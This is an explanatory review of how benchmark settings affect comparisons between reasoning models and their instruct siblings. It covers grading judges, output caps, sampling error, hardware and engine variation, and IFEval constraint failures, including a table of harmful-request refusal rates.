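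The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) also describes leniency in model judges. On MATH-500, one judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%. Judges can even accept responses without a solution. Llama-3-70B accepted, on average, 80.6% of responses that consisted of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase for reasoning, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. The scoring model AceMath-7B-RM was too strict in another test, where it accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

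The choice of judge still matters when the judges are stronger models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares frontier models as judges of long, complex tasks. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements. On research tasks, it was more permissive and often accepted partial reasoning or near-matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 remained strict about facts and formatting.

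### Length, output caps and a rerun

Pall found no association between response length and the judge's reversals after adjusting for task and model. If that adjustment compared responses within each model, however, one model's generally wordier style could still help explain the change in ranks, because a longer response has more chances to differ from a short reference.

The output caps also differed, because Pall had set them separately for each provider to control cost. They ranged from 200 tokens for Llama-3.3-70B to 2,048 for R1-Distill-70B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no explicit cap. The caps therefore favoured R1-Distill-70B, which still came last.

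The software also saved only the first 200, 300 or 500 characters of each response, depending on the model, which could cut off an answer that came at the end. On the three judged tasks, 19.5% of R1-Distill-70B's responses had reached its 300-character limit. Pall therefore repeated the comparison on the 190 questions for which no model's response had reached its limit. R1-Distill-70B was still last with string matching, at 70.0%, and tied for first under the combined rule, at 98.4%. These questions exclude the contradiction task, on which it did well. Its string-matching score on all 344 questions from the other three tasks was 71.2%, so removing the shortened responses hardly changed that score.

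Pall also reran eleven of the twelve models with a shared cap of 512 tokens and saved the full responses; Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer available. With string matching alone, R1-Distill-70B rose from 75.1% to 85.7%, while Llama-3.3-70B rose from 83.7% to 84.7%. R1-Distill-70B went from last of twelve to second of eleven, one question behind Gemini 2.5 Flash. No other model's score moved by more than 4.2 points.

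A larger cap can't be the reason, because R1-Distill-70B's cap was cut to a quarter of its former size. Saving the full text may have helped, but among the other ten models, those with more shortened responses in the first run tended to gain less or score lower in the rerun. Pall suggests that a change in how the model was served may also have played a part. Both runs used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting the models. In a later test, the host returned the model's reasoning in a separate field. Several answers in the rerun were also shorter. One that had been a full sentence followed by "Answer: Fifteen crore rupees" became just "fifteen crore rupees". If the host separated the reasoning during the rerun, the scorer would have received a cleaner answer, but Pall considers the cause unresolved.

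It is also unclear how much the model reasoned. Only 1.2% of its responses in the rerun reached 512 tokens, so its traces must have been short, if it wrote them at all. DeepSeek warns that its R1 models sometimes leave the reasoning section empty, which can lower performance, and recommends forcing them to start with a trace. It also recommends a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7, no system prompt and an average over several runs. IndiaFinBench used the same settings for every model, but its temperature of 0 and system prompt went against DeepSeek's recommendations.

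### What each method measures

Pall recommends the string-matching score to someone building a compliance system that reads model output mechanically, and the judge's score to someone who wants to know which model is more likely to be right in substance. String matching suits the first purpose because it gives the same result every time. The prompt also asked for only the answer, so a model that adds an explanation has not followed the instructions.

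Still, the rule measures how closely an answer matches one person's wording more than whether software could use it. A program that needs a percentage can usually handle "50%" more easily than "fifty per cent", but the rule can reject the first and accept the second. To test whether a model can supply exact formats, the evaluator should specify the format in the prompt and check for it, as instruction-following benchmarks do.

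The judge comes closer to assessing content because it can match facts that are worded differently. But its score also depends on which model does the judging, how the instructions define a match and how it treats unfinished reasoning. Pall treats neither score as the truth and recommends publishing both, with the range between them to show the uncertainty. For this pair, the range runs from an 8.6-point lead for the instruct model to a 3.7-point lead for the reasoning model, so the evidence doesn't establish which model understands the regulations better.

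This comparison also covers only one pair of models on one benchmark, whose 406 questions draw on only 34 documents. All twelve models got the same result on 148 of the questions, so fewer than two-thirds of the questions can distinguish between any of the models.

Grading errors are less common on questions with simpler answers. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, the strict program misgraded about 8.7% of responses overall, mostly where the reference answer had several parts or an unusual form. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers, it misgraded 0.7%.

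## Small reasoning models re-tested against their instruct siblings under one protocol

AIME is easy to grade because its answers are whole numbers, but the contest has only 30 problems a year, so scores vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the model. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested 33 models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters under one protocol to see which published gains would hold. Models trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces clearly beat their instruct sibling, but most models trained by reinforcement learning did not.

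### Why the published scores weren't comparable

Developers had tested these models in different ways. They tested s1.1-7B at a temperature of 0, and Bespoke-Stratos-7B at a temperature of 0.7 with a different evaluation framework (the program that prompts the model and grades its answers). Across the models, the number of attempts at each AIME24 problem ranged from 1 to 64, and the output cap ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

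*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Oat-Zero-7B and reported a score of 43.3% on AIME24. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, that score came from one attempt per problem at temperature 0. When they re-tested the model, it averaged 28.0% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points between runs. Luck in a single run is unlikely to explain the whole 15-point difference, so the settings probably contributed.

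The team re-tested every model on the same type of rented machine, with one A100 GPU. They used one framework, LightEval, and one inference engine, vLLM, which is the software that runs a model and generates its tokens. They averaged ten runs on AIME24, AIME25 and the 40-problem contest AMC23, and three runs on the larger sets of maths and science problems, MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

The team tuned temperature and top-p separately for each model, then kept those settings for all six benchmarks. Each model also got its own chat template.

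### Trained on traces, or by reinforcement learning

The first three reasoning models below were trained on written traces, and the last two with reinforcement learning. All are from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and are the same size. Each cell gives the average score and the standard deviation across runs.

| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
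| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 77.1 ± 1.2 | 34.9 ± 1.0 | 38.7 ± 1.0 |
| s1.1-7B | 19.0 ± 3.2 | 21.0 ± 5.5 | 80.8 ± 0.6 | 37.5 ± 1.1 | 48.2 ± 1.4 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 20.3 ± 4.3 | 18.0 ± 4.8 | 84.7 ± 0.5 | 39.1 ± 1.3 | 51.9 ± 1.1 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 | 88.3 ± 1.4 | 37.9 ± 3.8 | 55.6 ± 1.4 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | 14.0 ± 2.1 | 4.3 ± 2.7 | 77.9 ± 0.8 | 33.0 ± 0.2 | 39.0 ± 0.1 |
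| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 19.7 ± 2.9 | 15.7 ± 2.7 | 83.9 ± 1.1 | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 47.6 ± 1.7 |

The three trace-trained models beat the instruct model on every benchmark, including AMC23. OpenThinker's lead on AIME was about 18 points in both years.

The team also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. On AIME24, s1.1-7B's lead over its instruct sibling grew from 5.7 points with one attempt to 10.9 with five and 13.5 with ten. Other researchers had suggested that reasoning training narrows the range of solutions a model tries, which would have made the lead shrink.

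SimpleRL-Zoo was about level with the instruct model, slightly ahead on AIME24 and slightly behind on AIME25. Open-Reasoner-Zero did much better. Hochlehnert and colleagues write that it beat the instruct model by large margins on all benchmarks, but their table shows it 3.3 points behind on Minerva.

Among the models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the result depended on which year's AIME was used. LIMR and Oat-Zero, both trained by reinforcement learning, scored 30.7% and 28.0% on AIME24, well above the 15.7% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. On AIME25 they scored 7.8% and 8.8%, below the instruct model's 10.7%, and they also trailed it on MATH-500. AIME24 alone would have suggested that reinforcement learning nearly doubled the score. The team suspects overfitting to AIME24.

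OpenThinker2-7B scored 53.0% on AIME24 and 41.0% on AIME25, far above the original OpenThinker, but only 81.6% on MATH-500, where the original scored 88.3%. The team again suspects overfitting, because OpenThinker2 did worse on benchmarks its developers had not reported. That explanation is less convincing here, since MATH-500 is easier than AIME. A prompt or answer format that didn't suit the model could also have lowered the MATH-500 score.

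These results don't show that training on traces works better than reinforcement learning. The trace-trained models started from a finished instruct model and learned from a much stronger teacher, while the models trained by reinforcement learning started from a base model and had no such teacher. Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% on AIME24 before this training, so even SimpleRL-Zoo improved a good deal on its starting point.

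### A pair that can't share a generous cap

One of the largest sibling gaps in the study was between two models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 52.3 ± 6.3 on AIME24, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 15.7 ± 3.9. The token limit was 32,768 for the reasoning model and 4,096 for the instruct model.

Other tests gave similar scores. Hugging Face's model card for *OpenR1 Distill 7B* lists 51.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, also measured with LightEval, and Liu and colleagues got 16.7% for the instruct model.

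The evaluators couldn't simply raise the instruct model's cap, because the limit comes from how the model tracks word order. Before comparing two tokens, it rotates their internal representations by angles that depend on each token's position in the text. Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-Math-7B / config.json*, the base model's configuration file, sets a maximum of 4,096 positions, which the question and response must share. A longer text would include positions beyond the range the model was built for.

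A developer can extend the range by changing the model. Hugging Face did this to train its own reasoning model on texts of 32,000 tokens. It started from a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the rotation setting raised from 10,000 to 300,000, which makes most of the angles grow more slowly with position. An instruct model altered and retrained in this way would no longer be the one that Qwen released.

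The evaluator can instead lower the reasoning model's cap. Liu and colleagues did this because their own models had the same 4,096-token window, but they also published results for the reasoning model with a larger cap.

| Model | Cap | AIME24 | AMC | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 3K | 16.7 | 53.0 | 83.6 | 42.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3K | 10.0 | 26.2 | 60.1 | 23.1 |
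| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8K | 33.3 | 68.4 | 88.1 | 47.7 |

The instruct model scores higher on all four benchmarks when the caps are equal, as one would expect if the cap cuts off many of the reasoning model's traces. Unequal caps let most traces finish, but the 36.6-point gap on AIME24 then combines the effects of a longer context window, training on traces and a stronger teacher. To separate these effects, a developer would have to train a third model with the longer window but without the traces.

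A longer context window alone would probably not help this instruct model much. Its scores were about the same with a limit of 3,000 tokens as with 4,096. On AIME24 it scored 16.7% with the lower limit and 15.7% with the higher one, and on MATH-500 it scored 83.6% and 82.9%. If the limit had been cutting off many useful responses, the extra tokens should have raised at least one of these scores. The short window matters more for training, because a developer must extend it before teaching the model to reason at length.

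Someone choosing between the two models as released can therefore use the scores of 52.3% and 15.7%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OpenThinker-7B are a better pair for estimating what training on traces adds, because both ran with the same 32,768-token limit.

### The sampling error with 30 questions

A benchmark score is an estimate of how a model would do on all questions of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of benchmark scores, gives the standard error for one attempt at each of N questions. With accuracy p, it is

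standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N).

For 30 questions at 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.25 / 30) = 0.091, or about 9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends nearly two standard errors each way, from about 32% to 68%.

The error has two sources. The model might do better or worse on another attempt at the same question, and the contest might have contained easier or harder questions. With k attempts at each question,

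variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between attempts / k) / N.

More attempts reduce only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance between attempts averages 1/6, which gives these standard errors:

| Questions | Attempts at each | Standard error |
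|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 9.1 points |
| 30 | 10 | 5.8 points |
| 30 | 64 | 5.4 points |
| 30 | Unlimited | 5.3 points |
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 points |

Increasing attempts per question from 10 to 64 hardly reduces the error. One attempt at each of 500 questions gives a much smaller error than 64 attempts at each of 30, with about a quarter as many responses.

The ± figures from Hochlehnert and colleagues cover only the variation between runs on the same questions. On the 30 AIME24 problems, s1.1-7B was clearly better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a lead of 6.7 points and a standard error of only 1.4 from averaging ten runs of each model. Judging contest maths in general also requires adding the error from the choice of questions. Combining the published averages and standard deviations with the formula gives a standard error of about 8 points for the gap, so an unusual set of questions could easily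 explain s1.1-7B's lead. OpenThinker's 18.2-point lead has about the same standard error and is harder to explain that way.

The estimate of 8 points treats the two models' errors as independent. Miller recommends basing the analysis on the difference between the models' scores on each question. Many of the same questions are probably hard for both siblings, so an unusually hard contest lowers both scores and affects the gap less. If their scores across questions had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of s1.1's lead would fall from about 8 points to 6. An outside reader can calculate the differences only if the evaluator publishes results for each question.

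Even then, AIME24 alone would not show that s1.1 is generally better. The evidence for that comes from the other benchmarks, especially s1.1's 13.7-point lead on AIME25 and 9.5-point lead on OlympiadBench.

### Variation between seeds, machines and frameworks

A seed is the number that starts the random choice of tokens, so each new seed gives a new set of responses. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure can't be a standard deviation for AIME24, because the largest possible value with 30 fixed questions and independent answers is 9.1 points. It is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. In the main results, the standard deviations on AIME24 are nearly all between 2 and 7 points. The team recommends at least ten runs on a benchmark this small.

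They also ran the same models on five computer clusters. Average AIME24 scores differed between clusters by up to 8 points for one 1.5B model and 6 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Chance accounts for much of this. In the main results, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's scores had a standard deviation of 6.3 across runs. If each cluster's score was an average of ten runs with that standard deviation, the highest and lowest of the five would typically differ by 4 or 5 points.

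*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how a change of hardware can alter a response even at temperature 0. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type and number of GPUs and on how many questions the software processes together. Usually the difference is too small to matter. But when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may be different.

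A long trace has many points where this can happen. The researchers tested four models on 12 hardware set-ups at temperature 0, using BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The table gives standard deviations across the set-ups.

| Model | AIME24 accuracy | AIME24 response length | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens | 1.04 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 211 tokens | 0.83 points |
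| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 9,349 tokens | 1.59 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 119 tokens | 0.94 points |

On AIME24, the reasoning models' accuracy varied two to five times as much as the instruct models' accuracy. On MATH-500, which has 500 questions, accuracy varied by less than two points for all four models. A single run at temperature 0 is therefore a poor way to compare siblings on AIME, and the reasoning model's score is less reliable than the instruct model's. Part of the difference in output length comes from the token caps, which were 32,768 for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the instruct models.

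Using 32-bit numbers removed nearly all of this variation but doubled memory use and running time. Averaging over more attempts also reduces it. With random sampling in BF16, the standard deviation between set-ups for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME24 was 1.7 points with 16 attempts per problem and 0.4 with 64. Changing the hardware therefore acts much like changing the seed and doesn't consistently help or hurt a model.

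Changing the evaluation framework can have a more lasting effect, because frameworks differ in their prompts and answer extraction. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested s1.1-7B on AIME24 in two frameworks with the same hardware, sampling settings and seeds. It scored 22.2% in LightEval and 17.7% in Evalchemy, while R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% in both. Over three runs of 30 problems, s1.1-7B's scores amount to 20 and 16 correct answers out of 90, so chance could explain much of the difference. Still, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.3%, so the choice of framework could change s1.1-7B's apparent lead over it from about 5 points to 10.

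### Shared or tuned sampling settings

Using the same temperature and top-p for every model may favor one sibling. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1, average scores moved by up to 15 points, and when they varied top-p, scores moved by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give higher peak scores but more variation between runs.

Temperature 0 is a common shared setting because it seems to remove randomness, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. The variation between attempts disappears, but the variance between questions triples, and more runs can't reduce the variance between questions.

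Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned each model separately, which avoids handicapping either sibling but leaves room for selective tuning. An evaluator who searches carefully for one model's best settings and uses the defaults for the other will widen or narrow the gap.

Trying the same settings on both siblings can still favour the one whose scores vary more, because the highest score in a noisy test is partly luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 11 temperatures with ten runs each, and temperature has no real effect. With the run-to-run variation measured on AIME24, picking the highest average would add about 3 points to the score of the reasoning model, OpenThinker, and 1.6 to that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose scores vary less.

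To avoid this, the evaluator can tune on one set of questions and report scores on another, with the same number of trials for each sibling. The evaluator can also use each developer's recommended settings, such as those Qwen published for Qwen3-Next, since the developer chose them before the evaluator saw any results. In the framework test, s1.1-7B scored 22.2% in LightEval with its default settings, compared with 19.0% with its tuned settings in the main results. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% with default settings and 28.7% with tuned ones. These differences are small enough to be chance, so tuning had no clear benefit for either model.

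### Changing only the inference engine

Verma cites *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), in which Pape, Evertz and Schönherr found that changing only the inference engine moved a reasoning model's GSM8K score by 16.6 points. They ran five models with five engines and with Transformers, a widely used library that served as the reference. They kept the weights, prompts, GPU and requested sampling settings the same, with a temperature of 0.

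| Engine | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 78.5% | 90.8% |
| vLLM | 78.3% | 90.5% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% | 90.5% |
| SGLang | 78.2% | 90.5% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% | 90.5% |
| Ollama | 61.9% | 90.8% |

Four of the six scores for the reasoning model are nearly identical. The low scores came mostly from the engines' default settings. Ollama and LMDeploy added an extra marker at the start of the prompt. Removing it raised the model's score by 7.4 points in Ollama and 4.7 in LMDeploy, which brought LMDeploy level with the others.

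Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared in the text. A model working through a maths problem has to repeat numbers and phrases, so the penalty can push it away from the right token. Turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points.

Errors of this kind don't average out. At a temperature of 0.7, the model still scored 61.7% in Ollama. On a different type of GPU, the best and worst engines differed by 17.2 points.

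Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, also lost about 10 points in Ollama. Qwen3 4B was unaffected by the extra marker because its template doesn't use one. A hidden default may harm only one sibling, so running both in the same engine doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The evaluator should also check the exact tokens that reach each model and set every sampling option explicitly.

The study included a 30B Qwen3 model and its Thinking counterpart, though it capped the first at 2,048 tokens and the second at 32,768. On LiveCodeBench, the Thinking model led by 24.0 points in LMDeploy, 23.4 in SGLang, 21.2 in vLLM and 17.1 in Ollama, so the measured benefit of reasoning varied by about 7 points across engines.

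Smaller differences remain even when engines use the same defaults, because they carry out the arithmetic differently. On GPQA, individual speed optimisations changed the score of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by up to 3.5 points, or seven questions out of 198, and none consistently raised or lowered scores. Verma found that changing one component within a single engine altered the text of 39% to 55% of responses, though the text can change without changing the answer.

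An evaluator who tries several engines and reports the best result gains the same unfair advantage as one who tunes the temperature for only one sibling. Pape and colleagues therefore recommend choosing and reporting the engine before the test. When a published score doesn't name its engine, they advise rerunning both models in the same engine. This will often be necessary, since only 36% of 2,257 recent papers that ran language models locally and released no code named the engine.

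## Instruction-following tests, where the instruct sibling can win

A reasoning model usually beats its instruct sibling on maths benchmarks if it has enough tokens to finish, but the instruct model can win on tests of following exact instructions. The choice of benchmarks can therefore decide which sibling looks better. The largest gaps appear when researchers train a finished instruct model on reasoning traces. One such model, s1.1-32B, scored 40 points lower on IFEval than the instruct model it was trained from.

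### How IFEval checks a response

IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check. One prompt asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, with at least 300 words, no commas and at least three titled sections highlighted with asterisks. The program counts words and highlighted passages and searches for commas, but it doesn't check whether the summary is accurate. A response that copies the page's title fails because the title contains a comma.

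A response with 320 words, three highlighted sections and one comma meets two of the three constraints. Prompt-level scoring counts it as a failure, while instruction-level scoring gives credit for the two constraints it meets. "Strict" scoring checks the text as written, and "loose" scoring allows small formatting differences.

### Four reasoning models and their instruct siblings

In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (AAAI, 2026), Zhao, Sui and colleagues compared four reasoning models with the instruct models from which their developers had fine-tuned them. They ran the reasoning models with their official sampling settings and prompt formats, and scored IFEval at prompt level. They also tested the models on direct harmful requests from StrongReject and disguised ones from WildJailbreak, using GPT-4o to judge whether the model refused. Each cell below gives the instruct model's result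 first.

| Pair | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | StrongReject, refused | WildJailbreak, refused | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct / OpenThinker-7B | 67.8 / 34.2 | 54.4 / 39.0 | 95.2 / 37.3 | 10.7 / 12.5 | 399 / 3,057 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct / OpenThinker-32B | 77.3 / 54.2 | 67.1 / 58.1 | 95.0 / 46.0 | 13.3 / 5.8 | 350 / 2,829 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct / s1.1-32B | 77.3 / 37.3 | 67.1 / 43.8 | 95.0 / 49.4 | 13.3 / 4.9 | 350 / 3,348 |
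| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct / R1-Distill-70B | 89.8 / 76.9 | 70.5 / 71.6 | 95.6 / 89.2 | 19.5 / 28.3 | 385 / 1,187 |

The paper's text puts s1.1-32B's fall on IFEval at 47.38%, but its table shows a fall from 77.26 to 37.34, which is 39.9 percentage points, or 51.7% of the instruct model's score. The authors probably meant a relative fall, since other percentages in the text are relative. The text also reports that shortening the trace raised IFEval scores by 59.74% for s1.1-32B and 4.44% for QwQ-32B, but these are exactly the relative gains on MMLU-Pro. It gives a 250% increase in inference cost for s1.1-32B, although the model wrote nearly ten times as many tokens as its sibling.

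The results for the same pairs differ on other tests. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scores conversations from 1 to 10, s1.1-32B fell only from 8.32 to 7.98. R1-Distill-70B lost 13 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench and 11 on language, but gained 5 on data analysis. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to the large amount of code-formatted text in the model's training data.

The three smaller reasoning models refused fewer than half of the direct harmful requests, while their siblings refused about 95%. Much of this drop in refusals depends on the model writing a reasoning trace. When the researchers closed the reasoning section before the model could write in it, OpenThinker-32B refused 88.5% and s1.1-32B 64.8%. R1-Distill-70B's refusals of disguised requests rose from 28.3% to 89.1%, compared with 19.5% for its sibling. A high refusal rate on harmful requests doesn't show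 whether a model also refuses harmless ones that look similar.

### Did the IFEval program see the trace?

A trace left in the response can break many IFEval rules besides a word limit. For the summary of Raymond III's page, a single comma in the trace would fail the response even if the summary had none. An all-lowercase rule or a requirement to return only JSON would usually fail too. Leaving the trace in can also help a model, because a 200-word summary would pass the 300-word minimum if the program counted the trace.

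A developer of LightEval measured the effect while adding an option to remove traces. In *Added post processing (for reasoning tokens) to pipeline* (2025), clefourrier reports separate runs with and without the option:

| Model | IFEval, trace left in | IFEval, trace removed | AIME24, trace left in | AIME24, trace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.9% | 58.6% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3% | 68.4% | 40.5% | 41.3% |

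The trace lowered these models' scores by 26 and 33 points on IFEval but by only about one point on AIME, so an evaluator who checked the software only on maths would have missed the problem.

A third run could also have produced a false gap. It was meant to have thinking off, but Qwen3-0.6B was probably still thinking. The model scored 32.4% on IFEval and 10.7% on AIME24, compared with the reference scores of 54.5% and 3.4% that clefourrier had noted. Both results were close to those with thinking on and the trace left in. The command also spelled the setting that turns thinking off differently from a reviewer's comment on the two modes. With this run as the baseline, thinking would have appeared to add 26 points on IFEval.

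The AAAI paper doesn't say whether the IFEval program received the whole response or only the answer. Its preprint dates from March 2025, before LightEval had this option and before EleutherAI announced a similar one in its *lm-eval v0.4.9.1 Release Notes* (2025). The researchers may therefore have needed their own code to remove traces. They could evidently separate traces from answers, because they report the length of each.

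The scores suggest that they removed the trace for at least some models. R1-Distill-70B scored 76.9% on IFEval, and the preprint by Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), also titled *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, gives 83.9% for DeepSeek-R1. Such high scores would be surprising if the program had checked traces full of commas and mixed-case text. Software that recognised only some models' reasoning markers could still have left in the traces from s1.1 or OpenThinker.

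Better evidence comes from runs in which the models didn't generate a trace. When the reasoning section was closed immediately, s1.1-32B scored 42.3% on IFEval. In other runs, the model answered after reading a GPT-4o summary of the original trace. Its best score across these runs was 54.3%, still 23 points below the instruct sibling. A grading error could explain at most about 17 points of the 40-point gap, unless replacing the trace also made the answers worse. OpenThinker-7B scored 28% to 33% in these runs, no better than with its own trace, which is hard to reconcile with a large grading error.

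Evaluators could tell whether unfinished traces caused a low score by saving the text before and after removing the reasoning trace, as the LightEval reviewer requested. NVIDIA's tool also counts how many traces started and how many finished.

### Pairs released for general use

The gap on IFEval is much smaller when a developer prepares both versions for general use. Qwen3-Next Thinking even scored 1.3 points higher than Instruct in Qwen's results. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran hybrid models from Qwen and Tencent's Hunyuan family with thinking on and off, and removed the reasoning trace before scoring. The table gives prompt-level strict scores and the share of prompts where thinking turned a failure into a pass, or a pass into a failure.

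| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Fixed by thinking | Broken by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 73.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.1% | 49.7% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
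| Hunyuan-7B | 63.4% | 63.4% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% | 10.4% | 8.5% |

Thinking lowered every Qwen3 score and raised three of the four Hunyuan scores, but these differences are small for a test of this size. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B passed 28 prompts that it failed without thinking, and failed 35 that it passed without thinking. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of seven.

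The sampling settings may also matter more than the mode. Senthil Kumar used a temperature of 0, which Qwen doesn't recommend. With thinking on, Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.0% in that test, compared with 68.4% in clefourrier's test at a temperature of 0.6. The two tests also used different software, but the 9-point difference between them is larger than any gap between modes in the table.

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the reasoning version scored slightly lower in two stronger pairs under loose instruction-level scoring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without thinking and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2%, and DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, scored 83.3%.

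### Which constraints thinking helps and harms

The small changes in overall scores hide larger ones in opposite directions. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 constraint types by how thinking affected the Qwen3 models:

- **Planning (5 types), which tended to improve:** the number of words, how often a letter appears, the number of highlighted sections, the number of placeholders, and the first word of a given paragraph.
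- **Precision (9 types), which got worse:** all uppercase, all lowercase, no commas, quotation marks around the response, an exact ending, repeating the prompt, giving two separated responses, adding a postscript, and answering in a given language.
- **Neutral (11 types), with no consistent change:** these include JSON format, forbidden words and the number of bullet points.

Across the Qwen3 models, thinking raised the pass rate on Planning constraints by 5.3 points and lowered it on Precision constraints by 8.5. The split is partly circular, because Senthil Kumar chose the groups after seeing these results. Hunyuan is a fairer test because its results played no part in the grouping. With thinking, all four Hunyuan models improved on Planning, by 11 to 20 points, and got worse on Precision, by 5 to 10. A benchmark would therefore favour thinking over direct answers more if it had more Planning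 constraints and fewer Precision constraints.

Li and colleagues reached partly similar conclusions by reading responses to all 541 prompts. Most of their study compares models with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and found that the prompt lowered IFEval scores for 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score, for example, fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

| Constraint | Qwen3 with thinking on | Pattern found by Li and colleagues |
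|---|---|---|
| Use a letter a set number of times | Better | Better |
| Avoid commas | Worse | Worse |
| Use only lowercase | Worse | Worse |
| End with an exact phrase | Worse | Worse |
| Answer only in another language | Worse | Worse |
| Meet a word count | Better | Worse, by exceeding limits |
| Put the response in double quotes | Worse | Better |
| Return valid JSON | No consistent change | Better |

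The two studies agree most clearly on rules that a single stray word or character can break. A typical failure in Li and colleagues' examples is adding something helpful, such as an English translation after a response that had to be entirely in another language.

Longer answers leave more room for such mistakes. Among Qwen3 responses whose lengths differed by no more than 10% to 30% between modes, the Precision loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2, while most of the Planning gain remained. This doesn't prove that length caused the loss, because restricting the comparison also removes the responses that thinking changed most. Some of the very long "answers" may have been unfinished reasoning traces, which a rule that removes only complete ones would leave in.

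### Distraction or narrow training?

Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws the model's attention away from the constraints. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one. They averaged the weight on the tokens that state the constraints, first in direct answers and then in answers that followed reasoning:

attention drop = average in direct answers − average in answers after reasoning

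Attention to the prompt dropped in most cases, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct it dropped more where reasoning had made the response worse. But attention weights add up to 1 across all earlier tokens, so adding a reasoning trace normally leaves less for the prompt even if the model isn't distracted. The difference between better and worse responses is more informative than the drop itself, though it doesn't establish the cause.

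Other evidence suggests that the models can discuss a rule in their trace and still break it in the answer, rather than simply forgetting it. Senthil Kumar used a search-ranking model to score how closely each Qwen3 trace matched the constraint. For Planning constraints, the average score was highest in the 39 cases where thinking had turned a pass into a failure.

Some failures may begin before the model starts writing its trace. Senthil Kumar took Precision constraints that Qwen3 met only with thinking off and reran them with thinking on. Each rerun replaced part of the model's internal state for the prompt with the corresponding part from the thinking-off run. For 52% of the failures, at least one replacement fixed the problem, so how the model processes the prompt in thinking mode seems to matter, as well as the text of the trace. The replacement may also have changed the trace that followed.

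Trace length doesn't consistently explain the failures. Zhao and colleagues report longer traces where performance declined, but on IFEval this holds for only three of their five reasoning models. OpenThinker-7B's traces, for example, averaged 3,145 tokens where it did better than its sibling and 2,215 where it did worse. Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation.

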